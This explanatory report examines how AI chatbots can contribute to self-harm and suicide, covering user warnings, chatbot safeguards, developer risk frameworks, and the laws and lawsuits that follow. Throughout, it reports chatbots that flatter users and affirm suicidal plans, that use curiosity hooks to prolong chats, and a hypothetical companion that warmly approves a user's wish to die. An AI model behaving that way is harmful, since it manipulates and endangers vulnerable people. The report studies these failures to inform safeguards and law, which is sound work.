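Warnings about deepfakes had the largest effects, and they gave people a reason to reject the content itself. Labels about who wrote a message, or about a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, had much smaller effects. This fits the argument that recognising a source's motives does not refute what it says. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures. Deepfake warnings are also more specific than a banner about flattery, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the vague deepfake warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one.

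If this pattern holds, it is a problem for people in distress. A chatbot that tells a user she is a burden, or that nobody understands her, may not be making a claim that anyone can mark as fake, so the warnings available to her would mostly be the weaker kind.

### What carries over to self-harm

None of these experiments measured self-harm or suicidal thoughts, which researchers can't ethically try to cause. The usual precautions also screen out the people most relevant to this report. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Most participants in the other studies were probably calm, and they had little to lose. Those in the policy conversations risked at most a bonus of about three dollars.

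The results could overstate the danger. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which people were easy to persuade, and nobody had a personal reason to defend the fictional official. Most people are much more attached to their own lives than to a policy on drug imports. Staying in a chat for another 80 seconds is also a trivial concession, and someone who makes it may be able to refuse a serious one.

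They could also understate it. Participants talked for a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot they had never confided in. De Freitas and colleagues found that hinting at something untold worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but we can't tell from that comparison what happens after five months. Participants were also sober, awake and not in pain, so they were well placed to use any warning they received. Few of the messages confirmed something terrible that participants already believed about themselves.

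These errors may not cancel out. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain poorly predicted results in another, and that participants in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. If an experiment on investments can't predict what happens with supplements, it is unlikely to predict what happens in a suicidal crisis.

An experiment could also show that a warning works well on average but miss the people for whom it fails. Suppose a label protects 999 users in every 1,000 and does nothing for the remaining one. In an experiment with about 650 people per group, like the one on flattery, the labelled group would probably include no such person, and one such person would barely change the average. A label with no detectable average effect might also help a few people a great deal.

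Given these limits, the experiments are most useful for judging confident claims. They cast doubt on the claim that users are safe once they know they are talking to an AI, since that knowledge made no measurable difference in two large experiments with much less at stake. But they also give reason to doubt that awareness is useless. Warnings removed more than half of a deepfake's effect, and people who perceived a chatbot's intent were less easily held by curiosity.

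Researchers could test the effect of awareness without putting anyone at risk by using messages that help. In the randomised trials of the Papageno effect, stories about surviving a suicidal crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers. A new trial could give everyone such a story and tell half of them that an AI had written it to change how they feel. If the story still helped those readers, that would be direct evidence that an emotional message can affect vulnerable people who know its purpose. If the benefit disappeared, awareness would look more powerful than most of the existing experiments suggest, and honest labels would make supportive messages less helpful.

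## Safeguards built into chatbots

A warning relies on the user to resist the message, but companies can also build protections into the model, the conversation or the account that work even if a person in crisis doesn't notice the manipulation. Most companies use several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, but safeguards tend to miss the same conversations. For example, the indirect language that Sewell Setzer's chatbot responded to as romantic could also get past a risk detector. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous conversation in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 1,000, but if they miss exactly the same conversations, all three will miss one in ten.

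### Training the model

Training, which happens before any conversation begins, affects what a model tends to write. Anthropic rewards its Claude models for appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm, using human ratings and data based on the company's idea of Claude's character. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively. Google trains Gemini not to validate urges to self-harm, according to EMARKETER's *Google rolls out Gemini mental health features*.

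Anthropic's tests from late 2025 suggest that recent training has made the most difference in longer conversations. On single messages that showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. In conversations of several turns, the rates were 86% and 56%. Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%.

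Sycophancy was harder to undo. Anthropic had the models take over a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It still acknowledged significant room for improvement, and it suspected a trade-off between being warm and disagreeing with users. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users can find excessive. Anthropic has since reported that Opus 4.7, trained on new examples of relationship guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving such guidance.

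Training makes good replies more likely but does not guarantee them, and its effect can weaken during a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might refer a user to a helpline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

### Detecting risk across a whole conversation

A well-trained model can still fail, so companies also use *classifiers*, separate AI models that scan conversations for signs of danger. Anthropic's scans for possible suicidal thinking and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also runs classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and blocks those that break its rules, with stronger protections for minors. In 2025 it admitted that some replies had got through because the classifier rated them as less serious than they were. Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard that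 detects self-harm content, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that developers building on Meta's models can choose not to use it.

A detector that reads messages one at a time can miss a danger spread over several. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes a remedy called *safety summaries*. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a specially trained model writes a short factual note, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only if it is relevant to a later conversation. Suppose a user writes on Monday that she can't go on, and on Wednesday asks for help giving away her belongings. Wednesday's request looks harmless unless ChatGPT has a note about Monday's conversation.

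In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases, the rate of safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT suspicious of an innocent request, although OpenAI found that the quality of everyday replies stayed about the same.

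### False alarms and missed cases

Every detector has to trade false alarms against missed cases. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and in one of every 1,000, or 10,000 in total, the user is in danger of suicide. The company can set its detector to flag a conversation on weak signs of danger or only on strong ones.

| Setting | People in danger it flags | Other conversations it flags | People in danger it misses | Share of flags that are right |
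|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 6,000 | 9,990 | 4,000 | 38% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9,000 | 99,900 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Sensitive (catches 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 9,900 | 999,000 | 100 | 1% |

Even at the middle setting, 11 out of 12 alarms are false, because people who are not in danger outnumber those who are by 999 to 1. Moving from the cautious setting to the middle one adds about 30 false alarms for every additional person in danger it finds, and moving from middle to sensitive adds about 1,000.

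The best setting depends on what a flag sets in motion. If p is the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag and C the cost of acting on a mistaken one, then acting is worthwhile when

p / (1 − p) > C / B

An unneeded helpline banner briefly annoys a user. If a needed one does 1,000 times as much good as that annoyance does harm, the company should show the banner whenever p is above about 0.1%, and even the sensitive setting is accurate enough. A mistaken message to someone's mother may cause a family crisis. If a correct message does only four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, p must be above 20%, and only the cautious setting is accurate enough. A company can therefore use the same detector with a low threshold for banners and a high one for alerts.

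Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but at five minutes per conversation, reviewing every flag from the middle setting would take more than 1,100 people working eight-hour days. If a second detector first discarded 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones, about 136 reviewers could handle the rest, but the system would miss 1,900 people a day instead of 1,000. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the child-safety advocate Josh Golin wants OpenAI to publish how many chats it flags and reviews each day, how many people do the reviewing, and how long they spend on each chat.

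A false alarm in this example is a conversation with someone in no danger, such as a novelist or a student writing an essay. Detecting present distress is easier than predicting who will die by suicide, and a person in distress may benefit from a good reply even if they would never have attempted suicide.

### Changing the reply and leaving the role

Once the system recognises a risk, the chatbot has to respond well. OpenAI trains its models to give what it calls *safe completions*, which refuse the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest where that is safe. But a reply can avoid everything dangerous and still be of little use. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reply in 718 conversations, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. For each conversation, a clinician revised a checklist of what a good reply should do,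 and three AI judges scored 25 models against it.

The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step toward help that the clinician had specified. In most of those conversations, the model still offered some route to human help. The best model met 74.6% of the criteria for calming the situation, so current technology allows much better replies than most chatbots give.

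The checklists show how clinicians would like a chatbot to respond, which may differ from what helps a particular user. The rankings were also sensitive to reply length. A long reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist, but users may ignore it, as Sophie Rottenberg apparently did.

Role-play needs a further safeguard, because a model playing a character may fail to detect that the user has started to write about real life. Google limits the personas Gemini can adopt with minors so that it does not behave like a companion. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid ChatGPT to claim feelings for them, imply that it has a body or take part in sexual or violent role-play. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the teen settings that OpenAI launched in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised, but it still talked like a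 friend when testers posing as teenagers treated it as a person.

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist whom Frances interviewed, would extend such limits to adults. She wants firm blocks on language that romanticises suicide. She also thinks a chatbot asked to play a therapist should decline and help the user work out whom they could talk to. Blocking language that romanticises suicide depends on recognising it, and chatbots have often missed indirect language. Breaking character could also upset a user who is attached to the character, and tests with invented users can't show how often this would happen.

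### When stopping feels like abandonment

Some safeguards end the conversation instead of changing it. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy in February 2026 was for Gemini to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation when a message indicated a high probability of suicide or self-harm. They argue that cutting off a user in crisis may do harm.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) studied a milder form of withdrawal in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They asked 43 US therapists and trainees to play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor per message, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The therapists assessed 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

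Only 14% of the replies invited the client to say more. When the client disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% at the start of a conversation and 0.8% by the seventh message. Yet the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged clients to seek support, and it became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on.

Judd and colleagues warn that someone who has told a chatbot what they could not tell anyone else may take this as dismissal or abandonment. They cite research showing that asking patients about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thinking, so avoiding the subject is hard to justify clinically. However, they tested only one model, and therapists played all the clients. The study shows that the model departed from good clinical practice, but whether suicidal users would feel abandoned is an inference.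 Users would presumably feel more abandoned if a chatbot refused to continue the conversation, but the model never did so in this study.

There is also a good case for ending the conversation if safeguards weaken as it goes on, since each further reply could be dangerous. Ending Zane Shamblin's last conversation after the first reply that affirmed his plan would have spared him hours of similar replies. But it might also have left him alone in the middle of the night, or led him to another chatbot with fewer safeguards.

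Whiteside's proposals suggest a chatbot that would never help with a method or romanticise death, but would stay with the user for the next ten minutes, offer steps to reduce their distress and connect them to a crisis line. This is better than ending the conversation or leaving it open-ended, provided the model remains reliable for those ten minutes, which it may not after hours of agreeable replies. One possible solution is to continue with a fresh copy of the model, given only a short safety note, so that it has no long run of bad replies to imitate.

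### Offering a helpline

Referring users to a helpline is the most common safeguard. When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, Claude's website displays a banner with resources from ThroughLine, a company that lists services in more than 170 countries. In *An update on our mental health work*, Google describes a "one-touch" display for Gemini that lets a user in crisis contact a hotline. ChatGPT refers users to 988 in the US and the Samaritans in the UK. Saltz and Leibowicz note that Grok's referrals are reportedly inconsistent.

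Tests usually measure whether a referral appears. When Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT, it missed more than one in four of the messages that child psychiatrists had decided beforehand needed a referral. Anthropic's tests measure how Claude replies, so they can't show how many people who saw the banner called for help, or what happened to those who did. A referral also does little good if the same reply supplies harmful material, as Axios reported some replies did in Transluce's tests.

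Some people have reasons not to call a crisis line. They may know that its staff can send the police if the danger seems imminent, or fear that a hospital will hold them against their will. For minorities at higher risk of police violence, a visit from officers can be dangerous. A chatbot will not address these fears by repeating the crisis line's number, but it might by asking about them.

Clinicians prefer a *warm handoff*, in which the person already helping a patient introduces them directly to the next helper. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. As of early 2026, they knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users directly to a person. Google's one-touch display removes some steps, but the user still has to make the call and explain everything again.

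### Alerting other people

OpenAI now has two systems for alerting people the user knows. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Since May 2026, adults have been able to choose a trusted contact, who must accept the invitation (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If OpenAI's detector later finds a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read what happened, which OpenAI aims to have them do within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, ChatGPT tells the contact that self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, without sharing the conversation.

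An hour is fast for a company with a billion users, but elevated suicidal states last only one to three hours on average. The feature also helps only people who set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer who created a new account saw no mention of the feature. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures.

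Suicidal people in focus groups run by Whiteside's organisation had wanted such a feature so that they could choose someone while thinking clearly. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubts that it will reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because many of them believe they are a burden. Those who most need a contact may therefore be reluctant to name one.

The parental alerts performed poorly in Common Sense Media's tests. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly from them about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but none of the linked parent accounts received an alert. Two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts between them. Two arrived within an hour, one after three hours and one after three days.

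Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but four alerts are too few to establish this. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That could explain some of the failures, but not those on accounts linked for longer. A parent who relies on these alerts may assume that all is well when none arrives.

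Anthropic does not offer a trusted contact feature, but it has a procedure for handling concerns that users or others report. It says its assessments draw on evidence-based methods for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is.

Alerts and reviewers also reduce users' privacy. Many people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will know. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US medical privacy law, and that users often can't tell how companies use their disclosures or how long they are kept. Someone who learns that a stranger may read the conversation could stop mentioning suicide, and the detector would then miss the risk. OpenAI cited privacy in August 2025 when it explained why it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

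For adults, choosing a contact in advance answers much of this objection, though a reviewer may still read the conversation. For teenagers, an alert may go to a parent they have reason to fear. One of Common Sense Media's invented users, a 14-year-old whose mother had died and whose father was abusive, told ChatGPT that she feared what he would do if it contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert to such a father could put a real girl in danger. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring trusted contacts for teenagers, with parental oversight, but in a case like hers that would still involve the abusive parent.

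### Limits on age, memory and time

Age limits are meant to keep chatbots away from the people they might harm most. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit gradually. A gradual reduction makes sense if some of the harm comes from losing a companion, as Setzer's mother came to believe about her son.

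Such a ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how the company would check. Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to confirm that they are adults, and it disables accounts that it establishes belong to minors. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the topics users discuss and when they use ChatGPT. In Common Sense Media's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

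Parents can also switch off ChatGPT's memory for a linked teenager and set quiet hours when the teenager can't use it, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. Without memory, the model is less likely to continue an earlier despairing conversation, but it may also lack the context that would make a new request look dangerous. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to provide that context. Quiet hours could prevent harmful late-night conversations, but they could also prevent helpful ones.

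ChatGPT suggests a break to users of any age during very long sessions. The suggestion is easy to dismiss, particularly for someone using the chatbot to avoid being alone. None of these companies' accounts shows whether limits on time or memory reduce self-harm.

### Manipulation in developers' risk frameworks

Large AI developers also publish risk frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities a model might acquire and what the company will do if it does. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework. King describes the level as covering models that people could misuse to systematically change others' beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tests for it with studies like the one Akbulut and colleagues ran.

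Such studies could reveal a general ability to manipulate, but their results did not carry over between topics, so they provide little evidence about self-harm. Google DeepMind tests its safeguards on dangerous topics separately. The threshold also concerns deliberate misuse. A chatbot that harms people because it is too agreeable might not need to be especially good at manipulation and could stay well below the threshold.

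The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion among the risks it tracked. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and chose to address it through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This is partly reasonable, because the harm depends heavily on how a product uses the model and who is talking to it. But such rules do not commit OpenAI to hold back a model that turns out to be exceptionally manipulative.

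Even if OpenAI had kept persuasion on the list, the framework might not have covered the deaths described in the lawsuits. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suicides happen one at a time, and it is rarely possible to show how much a chatbot contributed to any of them, so a product could do a great deal of harm before anyone could show that it met this definition.

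## Laws, lawsuits and liability

Laws can penalize companies or let injured people sue, and companies can't rewrite them as they can their own risk frameworks. Whether a law covers a chatbot that contributed to a suicide depends mostly on what the law requires someone to prove. Some laws require proof that a person meant to cause harm, others that harm was likely, and others only that a safeguard was missing. Most of the publicly known deaths happened before the newest of these laws took effect, so the families' lawsuits rely mainly on older rules about product liability and negligence.

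### Laws that require intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to physically harm themselves, including by suicide. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days after a warning to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000.

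In the UK, section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to encourage or assist serious self-harm, punishable by up to five years in prison. It took effect on 31 January 2024. The prosecution must prove that the person's act was capable of encouraging serious self-harm and that the person intended it to, but not that anyone was hurt. Encouraging suicide is a separate, older crime that also requires intent.

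These laws fit a harasser who uses AI to write cruel messages, but they fit a careless company badly. A company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking is trying to lengthen conversations, not to harm users, even if it knows that some will be harmed.

The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would punish anyone who makes a chatbot available while knowing that it encourages suicide or self-injury, or while recklessly disregarding that fact. A company that ignored its own warning signs could be guilty even if it did not intend harm.

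### The EU's test of likely harm

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two relevant practices. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

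The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so nobody has to prove that the company wanted the harm. But the ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which leaves unclear whether someone must have intended the manipulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. The guidelines exclude incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. They don't bind the courts, which will have to decide how much prevention is enough.

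Recital 29, which explains the Act's ban on manipulation, also covers techniques that people are aware of but still can't control or resist. A company therefore can't escape Article 5 just by showing that the user knew the chatbot was manipulating them.

### Duties to detect, refer and disclose

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies that offer AI companions in the state to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties.

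California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have and publish a protocol for preventing their companion chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include crisis referrals. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

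Both laws define companions by what the system does. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. The definitions matter because six of the eight publicly known deaths followed use of ChatGPT or Gemini, which their makers offer as general assistants. A court could easily apply California's definition to an assistant that remembers its user and talks like a friend, but New York's would be harder to apply.

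China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft would ban content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, and emotional manipulation that harms users. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. This would go well beyond showing a hotline number, but it would also intrude much more on the user's privacy. The rules as adopted may differ from the draft.

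### A companion that nobody meant to be harmful

Suppose Lena, who is 34, talks to a companion chatbot every night for six weeks. The company trained it on users' ratings, and it has learned to agree with users. When she writes that she wants to die, it tells her the wish makes sense, and over time it approves more warmly. A banner with a crisis number appears twice. Lena dies by suicide. Nobody at the company intended the chatbot to approve of her wish or noticed that it did.

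| Law | What someone must show | Does it reach the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | It aimed to encourage self-harm | No |
| UK, section 184 | A person intended to encourage serious self-harm | No |
| EU, Article 5 | A banned practice distorted her behaviour, with significant harm at least reasonably likely | Possibly |
| New York | It made no reasonable effort to detect and refer, or gave no notices | Only if its safeguards were inadequate |
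| California, SB 243 | It had no adequate protocol, or broke another duty, and this caused an injury | Possibly |
| China's draft | The chatbot encouraged suicide, or no human took over | Yes |
| Product liability and negligence | A defect or carelessness helped cause her death | Yes, if the family can prove it |

The EU case would depend on whether warm agreement is a manipulative technique or just a bad reply. Klenk counts influence as manipulative if it is careless about reasons. That test would help the regulator, because the chatbot would have agreed with Lena whatever she had written. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would be easier to apply if Lena had a long-term mental illness that counted as a disability, since loneliness alone might not qualify.

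Under New York's law, the company could show every notice and both banners while the chatbot kept approving of Lena's plan between them. Lena knew all along that it was an AI, and in the experiment on flattery, an AI label made no detectable difference.

Under SB 243, the company would argue that it had a protocol and that no protocol works every time. Lena's family would answer that a protocol for preventing such content can't be adequate if it let the content through for six weeks. The family's reading is better, because otherwise a company could comply just by publishing a protocol. A single bad reply would be much weaker evidence that the protocol was inadequate.

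If the company's software had flagged Lena's messages and staff had ignored the flags, the outcome under Texas and UK law probably wouldn't change, but the company would look reckless under the GUARD Act. The flags would also be strong evidence of negligence.

### Product defect and negligence

Under *strict product liability*, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. In California, plaintiffs can prove a design defect in two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Alternatively, plaintiffs can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

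The alleged defects are mostly features that users like. The petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. Sycophancy is much easier to call a defect than round-the-clock availability, because it has no obvious benefit to a suicidal user that would offset its risk, while a chatbot that answers at 3 a.m. may save someone's life.

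In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI argued that product liability law did not apply to it. In the motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company described its app as a service and its characters' words as intangible content. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expression within it.

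It isn't clear whether the law would treat sycophancy as a flaw in how the company trained the model or as part of the text the model produced. The family can describe it as a training flaw, but a jury will see it only in the text.

To win a separate claim for *failure to warn*, a family must usually show that an adequate warning would have made a difference. That is harder to show if labels about flattery barely change how people respond to it. But such evidence would also strengthen the design claim, because the company could no longer say that a label would have been enough.

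To prove *negligence*, the plaintiff must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. A chatbot company could argue that it owes even less to a stranger. But the claim in *Nally* was mainly that the counsellors had failed to help, and courts are much more willing to hold people responsible for making a danger worse. So Rottenberg's parents would probably have had a harder case than Shamblin's if they had sued.

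Plaintiffs can also argue that the company was negligent because it broke a statute, which is called *negligence per se*. Shamblin's parents base this argument on the crime of manslaughter, and Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes them as the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI committed it. They also claim that the company deliberately encouraged suicide. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), which analysed the complaint, they base this claim on how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. The claim is bold, because OpenAI may have chosen the design deliberately without intending to encourage suicide. The ordinary defect and negligence claims do not depend on it.

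California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the argument that Character.AI raised.

### Proving causation when suicide has several causes

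Courts long treated suicide as the person's own free act, so someone whose carelessness contributed to the death was not considered its legal cause. California recognised exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A merely negligent defendant can be liable if the person could not control the impulse to die. Chatbot companies are likely to rely on the older rule, and families on the exceptions. The uncontrollable impulse exception is hard to apply to a chat log, because a long, coherent conversation can look like evidence that the person made a deliberate decision.

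If the case gets past this obstacle, the chatbot must have been a *substantial factor* in the harm under California law, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It need not be the only or main cause, but it usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway.

In the Raine case, OpenAI cites Adam's suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. Being unusually vulnerable generally does not defeat a person's claim, so Adam's history helps OpenAI only so far as it shows that he would probably have died even if he had never used ChatGPT.

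Statistics can't easily settle that question for one person. Suppose that, among similar people in distress, 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a month without encouragement from a chatbot, and 15 would with it. If R is the ratio between the two rates, the share of deaths in the encouraged group that the encouragement caused is

(R − 1) / R

Here R is 1.5, so the chatbot caused one third of the deaths, or five of the 15. A civil court asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused a particular death, so all 15 families would lose if they had only these figures. If R were 4, all the families would win, including the quarter whose relatives would have died anyway. Nobody has measured R for chatbots.

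Families who sue need evidence about the individual, and chat logs provide an unusual amount of it. They can show that someone hesitated, what the chatbot replied, and how long the person waited before acting. Michelle Carter's conviction also rested on what she said while Conrad Roy was hesitating. Chat logs can't show what the person would have done without the reply, but a jury does not need certainty.

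### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops courts from punishing most speech, including much that is harmful. Character.AI compared *Garcia* to earlier suits that blamed suicides on music, films or games. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* mentions one such case from the 1980s, in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song.

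Judge Conway allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not yet prepared to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. She let the claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment proceed, but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google and Character.AI's two founders also remained in the case.

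Conway left open whether chatbots' words are protected, which Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* fairly calls a "punt". The case settled before she had to answer the question.

Tech Justice Law, which represented Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, reads the ruling as meaning that the chatbot's outputs lack the human intention that expression requires. The lack of intent protects a company from the Texas law, but if courts adopt this reading, it would also weaken the company's claim that the outputs are somebody's speech.

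That view also has a serious problem. If nothing a chatbot writes counts as speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it. Developers also make choices about what their models should and shouldn't write, and readers have an interest in the answers whoever or whatever produced them. It would be better for courts to treat the output as speech but still allow liability for a system that encourages the suicide of a particular person who has disclosed a wish to die. Such a system differs from a song, which is the same for everyone who hears it and can't respond to a listener's despair.

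Minnesota's Melchert-Dinkel ruling protected encouraging suicide but not assisting it, which left less room for liability. If other courts take the same approach, families who can show that a chatbot gave practical help will have a better chance than those who can show only encouragement. Courts in other states don't have to follow Minnesota, and they may treat civil suits over a defective product differently from criminal bans on speech.

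Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. Garcia argued that it did not apply. She probably had the better argument, because a chatbot composes its own replies, though a Character.AI user who wrote a character's description contributed to that character's replies.

### Settlements, coordinated cases and state suits

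In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports five settled cases, including Garcia's. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it meant that no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

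The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raine and Shamblin suits, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, also called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal arguments that the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported the petition, but Adam Raine's father and the bank that sued in a related case opposed it. Murphy's order paused all 12 suits until a coordinating judge was assigned.

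Murphy's order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. Not every case in the group concerned suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' count that five of the first eight involved wrongful death. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That article is about Mathias Habib's family, whose suit shows that people far outside the United States can try to use Californian law against a Californian company.

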